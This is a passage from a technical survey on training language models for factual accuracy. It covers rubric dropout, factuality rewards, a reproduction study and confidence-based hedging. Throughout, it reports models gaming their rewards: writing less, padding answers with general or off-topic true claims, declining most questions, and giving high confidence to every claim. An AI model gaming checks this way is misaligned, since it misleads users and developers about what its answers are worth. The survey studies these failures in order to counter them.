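A simpler remedy keeps the rubric but changes which criteria count at each step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed checklist is easy to exploit because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns the same credit every time. At each step, their method randomly removes 30% or 50% of the criteria before calculating the reward, but keeps at least three. It uses the same criteria for all answers to a question within a step, so their scores remain comparable.

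The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, both the verifier and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's two scores rose together at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria hidden. On science questions, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%.

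Random removal works less well when several criteria in a rubric require the same thing. One training rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Several of them state the same age-range requirement in different words, one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires a brief answer. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the larger model's scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

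Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On science questions with half the criteria hidden, the stronger judge's score for the larger model fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none. Almost every setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

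The method also does not address errors that the rubric never mentions. B meets every criterion that A meets, so it scores at least as high as A whichever criteria training hides. Dropout therefore helps mainly against a verifier that is too generous. The experiment could not have shown much more than that, because the stronger judge also scored the answers with a rubric and so was unlikely to mark down a false sentence that the rubric didn't cover.

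## Rewarding factual accuracy, and how such rewards go wrong

Checking the claims in an answer and making the result part of the reward is a more direct approach than using a rubric. Models trained this way often make far fewer errors. But a model can also raise its accuracy score by writing less, keeping to generalities or changing the subject, so the harder problem is to keep the answers useful.

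### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

The simplest method keeps DPO but changes how the preferred answer is chosen. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) call their version FactTune in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. For each pair of biographies of the same person, they preferred the one with the higher truthfulness score, which gave up to 45 pairs per person without human labelling. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

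The researchers tried two ways of estimating how truthful an answer was. The first, FActScore, checks claims against Wikipedia. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that fall into the largest group of matching ones. The model probably knows the answer if it says "cello" every time rather than naming eight different instruments. Because the score measures how consistent the model's answers are, a false claim could still score well if the model answers the question consistently.

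The table shows the average number of correct claims and errors per answer for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own version, trained with ordinary RLHF.

| | Biographies: correct | Biographies: errors | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| FactTune, using Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
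| FactTune, using the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The model trained with Wikipedia as the guide made more correct claims and fewer errors on both tasks. The version guided by confidence made 60% fewer errors in biographies, but also about 7% fewer correct claims.

FActScore both ranked the training pairs and graded the test, so the model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from an older Llama model before and after training. These checkers found that the accuracy of its biographies rose from 58% to 85%, while FActScore showed a rise from 67% to 92%. FActScore overestimated accuracy both times but showed about the same improvement.

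The writing changed as well. GPT-4 judged the trained model less conversational than the SFT model in 78% of 40 comparisons, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. The study covered only two narrow tasks and did not test whether the models remained good general assistants.

### FLAME's separation of factual instructions

A general assistant also has to write stories and give advice, where checking claims makes little sense. When Lin and colleagues trained their SFT model only on pairs ranked by accuracy, it won just 40.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the model trained by standard DPO. Their remedy, FLAME, trains for accuracy only on instructions that the SFT model classifies as fact-based, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

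The sorting affects both stages of training. In SFT, the model learns from human answers to the other instructions. For the fact-based ones, it learns from answers that the pretrained model wrote after seeing five examples, which should keep out facts the model does not know. In DPO, the researchers keep the standard preference pairs and add accuracy pairs for the fact-based instructions, each setting the most accurate of several answers against the least accurate. They drop a pair if the two answers' helpfulness scores differ by more than half a point out of five, so that the more accurate answer is never much less helpful.

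| | Standard DPO | Accuracy pairs only | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against standard DPO | 50% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Precision on biographies | 42.3% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| Biographies: correct claims and errors | 24.6 and 35.0 | 19.8 and 23.9 | 25.9 and 28.5 |
| Alpaca Fact: correct claims and errors | 22.9 and 34.6 | 17.5 and 19.0 | 24.1 and 25.5 |
| FAVA: correct claims and errors | 28.1 and 26.8 | 20.0 and 15.9 | 29.0 and 22.2 |

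FLAME produced five to nine fewer errors per answer than standard DPO, and slightly more correct claims. Its win rate of 51.2% on 805 test instructions is indistinguishable from 50%, so the extra accuracy did not measurably reduce helpfulness. The biographies still contained more errors than correct claims.

Most of the improvement on biographies came from SFT. Changing only the SFT answers and keeping standard DPO raised precision to 46.3%, which accounts for 4.0 points of the 5.6-point improvement. On Alpaca Fact, the accuracy pairs contributed more.

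Sorting instructions also mattered. In a version with ordinary SFT, applying accuracy pairs to every instruction raised precision on biographies from 45.0% to 46.8% but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Lin and colleagues then also tried sorting sentences, so that the checker could skip phrases like "Of course." That lowered precision to 42.9%, probably because the model was bad at telling which sentences needed checking.

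### What happens when precision is the whole reward

The model trained only on accuracy pairs gave about five fewer correct claims per biography than the standard one. A reward for precision can have this effect because leaving out uncertain claims raises the score. Suppose a writer could make four claims about a scientist that are 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% likely to be true. Including all four gives an expected precision of 81%. Dropping the least certain claim raises it to 88%, dropping the next raises it to 93%, and keeping only the safest raises it to 95%. Each deletion raises the average that a claim must exceed to be worth keeping, so the highest-scoring answer is a single sentence stating the safest claim.

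Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw a milder form of this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using FActScore as the factual reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, the model's precision rose from 53% to 65% and its recall fell from 50% to 47%. On LongFact, an LLM judge preferred the trained model to its starting point in only 29.6% of comparisons.

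A model can also keep its precision high by making general remarks instead of giving names and dates, or by writing about something else. In Chen and colleagues' early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore does not check relevance, so this answer scored well on both precision and detail. The researchers point out that, in the extreme case, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

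### A reward for precision, detail and quality

Chen and colleagues' solution is a reward with three parts. With $S$ supported claims out of a total of $T$, an answer earns

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, W$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm means that each further claim adds less than the one before. In the third term, $W$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and of winning the comparison. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

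Besides preventing an error, the added 1 changes how many claims the best answer contains. For the four claims about the scientist, the expected first term is 0.48 with only the safest claim, 0.62 with two, 0.66 with three and 0.65 with all four. The best answer now has three claims instead of one, even before the detail term is added.

Without the last term, answers A (9 of 10 claims supported) and B (28 of 40) earn the following rewards.

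| λ | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.82** | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | **0.84** | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | **1.05** | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | **1.36** |

A leads until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.13, and B leads above that. The last term can make this threshold much lower. If $\mu$ is 0.1 and the judge gives the win to B but not to A, B leads once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.03. A judge that favors unchecked detail can therefore bring back some of the pressure that the first term is meant to counter.

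Computing such a reward during training requires a fast fact-checker. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and checks in parallel. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 questions, each paired with the most accurate of ten sampled answers, and then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the fact-checker evaluates only the answer.

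Averaged over six sets of questions, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original in 54.4% of comparisons. A DPO version, trained on pairs of similar length so that it could not simply learn to write less, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but was preferred in only 37.8% of comparisons.

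The model that produced these main results had $\lambda = 0$, so the detail term had no effect. The table shows the results for other weights.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
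| Precision and quality | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for both precision and detail has the best trade-off in the table by claim counts, with the highest precision and eight more supported claims than the model rewarded for precision alone, but it has the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Errors can go undetected in a win rate, but here the win rate reflected a problem that the claim counts did not measure.

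Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 with the quality term in place added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. About 71% of the net additions were supported, compared with 73% of the claims from the model without the detail term. The rates may be this close because general statements are easier to get right. The judge still liked the longer answers less.

The headline model may have gained some of its detail in the same way. On the difficult Factory-Hard questions, its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and its precision from 22% to 55%, but its win rate was only 47.1%. It is very unlikely to have learned that much about these obscure subjects from training on other questions. The extra claims could be facts it had already learned but not used, or they could be generalities. The counts do not distinguish between the two.

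Chen and colleagues used different models to check answers during training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the policy had learned the quirks of one checker. But both versions of VeriScore work on the same principle, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### Nothing for an answer with any error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They collect up to ten web pages for each training question in advance. A language model then checks the policy's whole answer against the most relevant passages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

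A and B would both earn nothing if the checker caught their errors. Without its one false claim, A would earn 1, the same as the reply "I don't know." This reward penalises length even more heavily than precision does. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be true, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of containing no error, and one with forty has a 13% chance.

Any pressure to keep detail has to come from the KL penalty. Under the formula for the best policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. So in theory, training makes answers with errors less likely and leaves the proportions among error-free answers unchanged, although error-free answers tend to be shorter to begin with. In practice, the result depends on the strength of the penalty. In one test with a coefficient of 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative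 answers and its win rate dropped. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this and several other rewards. One baseline rewarded the answer's VeriScore, and another rewarded an LLM judge's rating of its overall quality. The first row gives the share of claims in long answers that the evidence did not support.

| | Original | DPO for accuracy | LLM judge's rating | VeriScore | Binary reward |
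|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 61.9% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval | 54.7% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Arena-Hard score | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Training on the judge's rating made the answers less accurate. In an example from the paper, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

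With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the lost claims were unsupported. A similar change to B would remove most of its 12 false claims and keep nearly all of its 28 true ones.

The checker looks only for contradictions, so it could miss an invented detail about an obscure person if no retrieved page mentions the matter. Song and colleagues' labels for VeriScore suggest that this could happen often, because search results contradicted very few of the unsupported claims. But in the biography test, which counted every unsupported claim as an error, such claims fell from about 21 to 5. Penalising contradictions apparently made the model less likely to make other unsupported claims too.

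The all-or-nothing verdict on the whole answer seems important, because policies exploited the variants that gave partial credit. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy added correct but less relevant statements. When the same checker gave a rating from 0 to 10, the policy learned the style that the checker rated highly.

The comparison with VeriScore is less fair to the three-part reward than it looks, because the VeriScore baseline appears to have lacked the quality term. Without that term, Chen and colleagues' own model also lost most comparisons. The developers of the binary reward also used the general benchmarks to decide when to stop training, which partly explains why helpfulness fell so little.

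### Rewarding the facts a model already knows

The binary reward relies on the reference model for detail. Li and colleagues' method, knowledge-level consistency training, instead rewards detail directly, but only for facts that the model has shown it can recall.

Before training, the pretrained model answers each question eight times, and the claims in its answers are extracted and checked against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivial ones, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model, which estimates how likely a claim is to be true from the claim alone. During training, an answer earns credit for covering the checklist, for getting the checklist facts it mentions right, and for the average truthfulness score of all its claims. Smaller terms in the reward encourage general quality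 and discourage excessive length.

A checklist drawn from the model's own answers does not push the model towards facts it never learned. Because those answers were about the question, the checklist would also give little reward for irrelevant facts, such as facts about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes. The method needs no searches during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, it scored an answer in about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore.

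The table shows Qwen2.5-14B trained directly from the pretrained model with different weights on the parts.

| | Pretrained model | Checklist only | Both parts | Truthfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 46.8% | 48.8% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| LongWiki: precision | 43.5% | 42.4% | 55.2% | 72.4% |
| LongWiki: recall, K = 32 | 66.1% | 67.8% | 68.1% | 36.9% |
| LongFact: win rate | – | 95.0% | 94.6% | 36.8% |
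| Factory-Hard: win rate | – | 81.5% | 65.5% | 15.3% |

Training on the truthfulness score alone produced the most accurate model, but its recall on LongWiki fell by almost half and it lost most comparisons. Training on the checklist alone produced answers that the judge favored but did not improve precision on LongWiki. Training on both raised precision on LongWiki by 12 points and kept recall slightly above its original level.

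The win rates near 95% were against a weak opponent, a pretrained model guided by only ten examples. In a harder test, Li and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through SFT and compared the trained model with that starting model. The win rates were 79.3% on LongFact and 66.5% on Factory-Hard. LongFact recall rose from 40% to 67%, and precision from 76.0% to 78.3%.

A simpler reward that added the number of claims to FActScore did almost as well, with a win rate of 70.3% on LongFact and an F1@64 of 0.685, against 0.692 for the full method. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that rewarding detail lowers the win rate. The starting models may explain the difference, since the Qwen SFT model made few supported claims and so had more useful facts left to add. Li and colleagues' judge also ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, whereas Chen and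 colleagues' judge assessed how well they followed the instruction.

The method teaches a model to state more of what it already knows, but it cannot add knowledge that the pretrained model lacks.

### An attempt to reproduce five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, and none reproduced in full. Two of the methods were FLAME and Chen and colleagues' three-part reward, called FactGRPO. The third, FactAlign, labels both whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, reward short answers to questions with a known solution and also give credit for declining to answer. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting and then compared all five on one model.

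The researchers retrained all the 70-billion-parameter models for FLAME. Precision on biographies was 54.2%, compared with 51.6% after standard DPO, a gain of 2.6 points that was less than half the published 5.6. The claim that greater accuracy does not reduce helpfulness did not hold, as FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with standard DPO, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The researchers used substitutes for the original reward models, which were unavailable, and for the original judge, which had been retired. They cannot say how much of the gap this explains.

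FactAlign's released model made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than the model it started from. When the researchers trained a smaller model themselves, its score fell. They had left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in, and the original paper also reports worse results without it.

KnowRL's published gain is reproducible but misleading. On 500 short factual questions, the released model's score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as its developers had reported. But the score excludes questions that the model declines, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so answering earns more than declining on average only if the model is more than two-thirds sure.

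The common benchmark used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the biographies and TruthfulQA, where models wrote their own answers.

| | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
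| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes very little. It was fine-tuned on very short answers, and after SFT its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's only significant gain was 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, and even that depended on the choice of $K$. Its large drop on TruthfulQA came from the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning.

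Amatya and colleagues also examined which answers the FactGRPO reward favors. The biography of Diego Suarez, with its general remarks about garden designers, scored 0.93 on the first term even though the model said it had no information about him. An average biography from the original model would score about 0.42. Winning the comparison with the reference answer adds only 0.1, so the average biography would still score far lower than the Suarez one. The quality term would reverse the order only if $\mu$ were above 0.5. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and still scored 0.67.

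These additions are filler claims, and answers with more of them received a higher average reward. The reward would therefore encourage filler, but this doesn't show that the model learned to exploit it in this training run. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, and the other methods that wrote at length had rates at least as high, up to 46%. The reward also hardly changed during training. Chen and colleagues' own longer runs provide better evidence of exploitation, since rewarding detail raised the claim counts and lowered the win rate. Ryu and colleagues' rubric reward counters filler by giving precision credit only to sentences that are both correct and necessary.

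The poor results on the common benchmark do not show that the methods fail at full strength. The researchers trained small adapters, which change far fewer numbers than full training does, and ran each method once on a single 8-billion-parameter model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and say that this run tests the reduced budget and not the method itself. For FLAME, they reused fine-tuning answers written by Llama 2 70B and by people, not by the model they were training, so this version left out part of what was supposed to make FLAME work. Their audit also showed that the scores are sensitive to the source of evidence.

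Some evidence from other work also suggests that factuality rewards work with more training. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method, so they had no stake in its success. The share of unsupported claims still fell by 21 points, close to the 23 points that Chen and colleagues reported for Llama. The same run lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points, which fits the reproduction's other finding that making a model more accurate can make it less helpful.

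## Giving less detail, or none, when the model is unsure

Even a model trained for accuracy has to write about things it is unsure of. It can state a doubtful claim as fact, hedge it, make it less specific, leave it out, or decline to answer. These choices differ in how much information the reader gets and how much risk of error remains. To choose between them, the model has to recognise which of its claims are doubtful, and current models are only moderately good at that.

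### One birth date, five choices

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for a biography of the film director George Cukor. The model wrote that he was born on 4 August 1899. He was born on 7 July 1899, so only the year was right.

To compare the choices, one needs a measure of how much each version tells the reader. Goren and colleagues use how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

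$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all things of the same kind, such as people, and $E_c$ is the set of those that fit the claim. A claim that fits everyone scores 0, and one that fits a single person scores 1. The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

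For Cukor, suppose the database lists 500,000 people born in the 1890s, 50,000 born in 1899 and 137 born on 4 August of that year. These numbers and the chances of error in the table are invented.

| Choice | What the biography says | Information | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State it | Born on 4 August 1899 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Hedge it | Born, I think, on 4 August 1899 | 0.70 | 50%, with a warning |
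| Give only the year | Born in 1899 | 0.34 | 15% |
| Give only the decade | Born in the 1890s | 0.20 | 2% |
| Leave it out | Nothing about his birth | 0 | None |
| Decline to answer | No biography | 0, and every other claim is lost | None |

Giving only the year keeps about half the information and removes most of the risk. Whether that is the best choice depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a true claim benefits the reader by its information score and a false one harms the reader by $c$ on the same scale. Among the unhedged versions, the full date is best if $c$ is below about 0.2, the year between 0.2 and 0.7, and the decade between 0.7 and about 10. Because the decade is almost certainly right, saying nothing is best only if $c$ is above about 10.

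A hedge does not make a claim less likely to be wrong, but it warns the reader that it might be. A hedged exact date also gives a reader who intends to check it something more specific to look up than the decade alone would. Hedges work only if the model uses them selectively, since a reader who sees "I think" before every claim cannot tell which ones to check. Many reward models also penalise hedges, so training can discourage them.

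### Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one

In a 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was wrong by nearly two decades, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Goren and colleagues point out that the sentence would have been true without the claim to be first. Their method, Selective Abstraction, makes such edits automatically:

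1. The model writes an ordinary answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, each of which follows from the one before. "Born in Warsaw" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe", and the last option is to say nothing.
4. It rates its confidence in each version and keeps the most specific one above the threshold.
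5. It turns the remaining claims back into continuous text.

The researchers manually checked 582 of the steps from one version to the next and found that 96% were valid. With a threshold of 75, the Cukor biography gives his birth date only as the 1890s.

They plot risk (the share of claims in the final text that Wikipedia does not support) against coverage (the share of the original answer's information that remains). The table gives points on this curve for two models, from a small test on ten biographies.

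| Threshold | gpt-oss-120b: information kept | gpt-oss-120b: unsupported claims | gpt-oss-20b: information kept | gpt-oss-20b: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.9% | 100% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 76.0% | 62.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 70.9% | 46.6% | 75.0% |
| 80 | 75.8% | 64.2% | 35.9% | 63.9% |

The risk falls steadily, but even at a threshold of 80 most of the claims are unsupported. The smaller model also omits much more information to reach the same risk.

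Coverage overstates what the reader loses, because it counts false claims as information. About 70% of the claims in the original Cukor biography were unsupported, so much of what the method removed was wrong.

The main experiment used five models, 183 biographies and 76 LongFact questions. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, making them vaguer with Selective Abstraction reduced the risk, averaged over the range of coverage, by a relative 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. Its average advantage over a simpler method, in which the model freely rewrites each doubtful claim, was 7% to 8%, and it had no advantage for gpt-oss-120b on biographies.

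Prompting the models to be only as specific as their certainty allowed worked less well than Selective Abstraction. At the same coverage, the risk was on average 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. Selective Abstraction is slower, though. With it, gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds per biography, compared with 109 for an ordinary answer.

A developer can also choose an acceptable level of risk and use it to set the threshold. On a set of sample prompts, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which each claim would have become true, then chooses one high enough for, say, 90% of the claims. In repeated trials, the average risk on new prompts was close to the target. This method controls the error rate over many claims, so any one answer can still have a much higher error rate.

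### Letting the user set the required accuracy

Selective Abstraction requires choosing a confidence threshold, a number that means little to most users. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let the user ask for a percentage of correct claims. They call this factuality-controlled generation, and they train the model to do it without editing its answer afterwards.

To create the training data, the researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split each biography into claims. The researchers then asked Mistral whether each claim was true or false and used the probability of the answer "True" as its confidence in the claim. They removed claims one by one, starting with those Mistral was least confident in, until the share of correct claims, as measured by FActScore, reached a target. GPT-4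 then combined the remaining claims into a new biography. The researchers repeated this for ten targets, from 10% to 100%, and fine-tuned Mistral on 3,302 of the resulting examples. The table shows how many biographies of 183 other people reached each target.

| | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
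| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The original model did slightly worse when the prompt asked for accuracy. Training helped, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the target. When asked for 100% accuracy, the trained model wrote a fully correct biography 23.6% of the time, but when asked for 90%, it wrote one that was at least 90% correct only 12.6% of the time. Users who wanted 80% or 90% would have done better to ask for 100%, although they would probably have got less detail.

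The paper defines informativeness in two ways, which makes it harder to tell how much detail the method preserves. The introduction defines it as the number of supported claims relative to the length of the answer, while the section on metrics defines it as the total number of claims, true or false. Answer B has 40 claims and answer A has 10, so B is four times as informative by the second definition. But A would be more informative by the first definition if the two answers use about the same number of words per claim, because A's precision is higher.

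Gong and colleagues plot accuracy against informativeness and report that, at about 90% accuracy, the trained model makes more claims than the prompted one. They describe the gap between the two curves as small.

### Training the model to give a confidence for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train the confidence estimates themselves. With their method, CURE, a model reasons about the question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It drops the claims below a threshold, normally 0.8, and writes the answer from the rest, giving its confidence beside each claim.

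They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four steps:

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 of its own answers. VeriScore checks the claims, and a larger model corrects the confidence to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
2. GRPO rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
3. DPO trains the confidence. The two answers in a pair make the same claims, but the preferred one has corrected confidence scores.
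4. A second round of GRPO trains the claims, without updating on the words and numbers that express confidence.

In the last step, an answer in the right format with $N$ claims earns

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, so a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The year of the scientist's move to Paris, at exactly 60%, would make no difference to the expected score. Answer A would earn 3 and answer B 4. B stays ahead as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.63, which is the precision of its added claims.

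The share of supported claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. Chen and colleagues' three-part reward had reached 47.1% and 79.4% with the same starting model. These results are not fully comparable, because Liu and Wang checked the claims that CURE lists, while VeriScore extracted the other models' claims from their text. Most of the improvement on biographies came with the confidence training, which raised the share from 49.2% to 64.7%. Some of that increase may be due to the filter, which can remove more false claims when they have lower scores.

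Liu and Wang measure informativeness as recall on FactRBench, which lists facts that the answer to each question should include. This fits the reader's interests better than the other two papers' measures because neither false claims nor filler raises the score. As expected, their curve shows that a higher confidence threshold raises accuracy and lowers recall. The best curve came from $\epsilon = 0.6$. Recall fell at $\epsilon = 1$ because even correct claims earn no reward at that setting.

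The curves lie above the results for the original model and Chen and colleagues' model. However, the accuracy figures are averages over three sets of questions that were not used to measure recall, so no point on the curves shows accuracy and recall for the same answers.

### When confidence does not track truth

All three methods need true claims to have higher confidence than false ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

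Goren and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b's biographies when the model rated its confidence using words and numbers. The best measure based on the probabilities of the words in a claim scored 0.69. When they asked the model whether a claim was true or false and used the probability of "True", the score was 0.35, worse than chance. CURE scored about 0.67 on each of three sets of questions.

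To see what such scores mean for an answer, suppose a filter removes the claims with the lowest confidence scores from answer B until half of its 12 false claims are gone. The table shows how many of the 28 true claims the filter also removes, assuming the confidence scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | True claims lost | Precision of what remains |
|---|---|---|
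| 0.35 | 19.8 | 58% |
| 0.50 | 14.0 | 70% |
| 0.67 | 7.5 | 77% |
| 0.74 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 82% |

At 0.67, the filter removes more true claims than false ones, although precision still rises. At 0.35, it makes the answer less accurate. Gong and colleagues used this kind of true-or-false question to decide which claims to remove from their training examples. The method may have worked better with Mistral than with gpt-oss-120b. If it did not, many of the examples trained the model to drop facts it could have kept.

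Raising the threshold does not remove errors the model makes with high confidence. Qwen3-4B wrote that the Oakland Raiders chose the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey 14th in the 2009 draft, when they chose him seventh. The error remained at a threshold of 99, while the model reduced his birthplace to "the United States".

Training can also make a model's confidence scores less useful. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and good confidence estimates together in one round of GRPO, about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. As the model made more correct claims, giving high confidence to everything became an easy way to earn the reward. CURE therefore trains accuracy and confidence estimation separately.

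Confidence scores can rank claims well and still be inaccurate as probabilities. On biographies, CURE's confidence differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the original model, whose confidence came from word probabilities. A reader who takes "0.9" beside a claim to mean a 90% chance of being correct could be badly misled.

### How often leading models guess

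Declining to answer is easiest to study with short questions, where a model either knows the answer or does not. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 such questions on 42 topics. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. In October 2026, the firm launched version 1.1 of the test after removing questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

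The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly.

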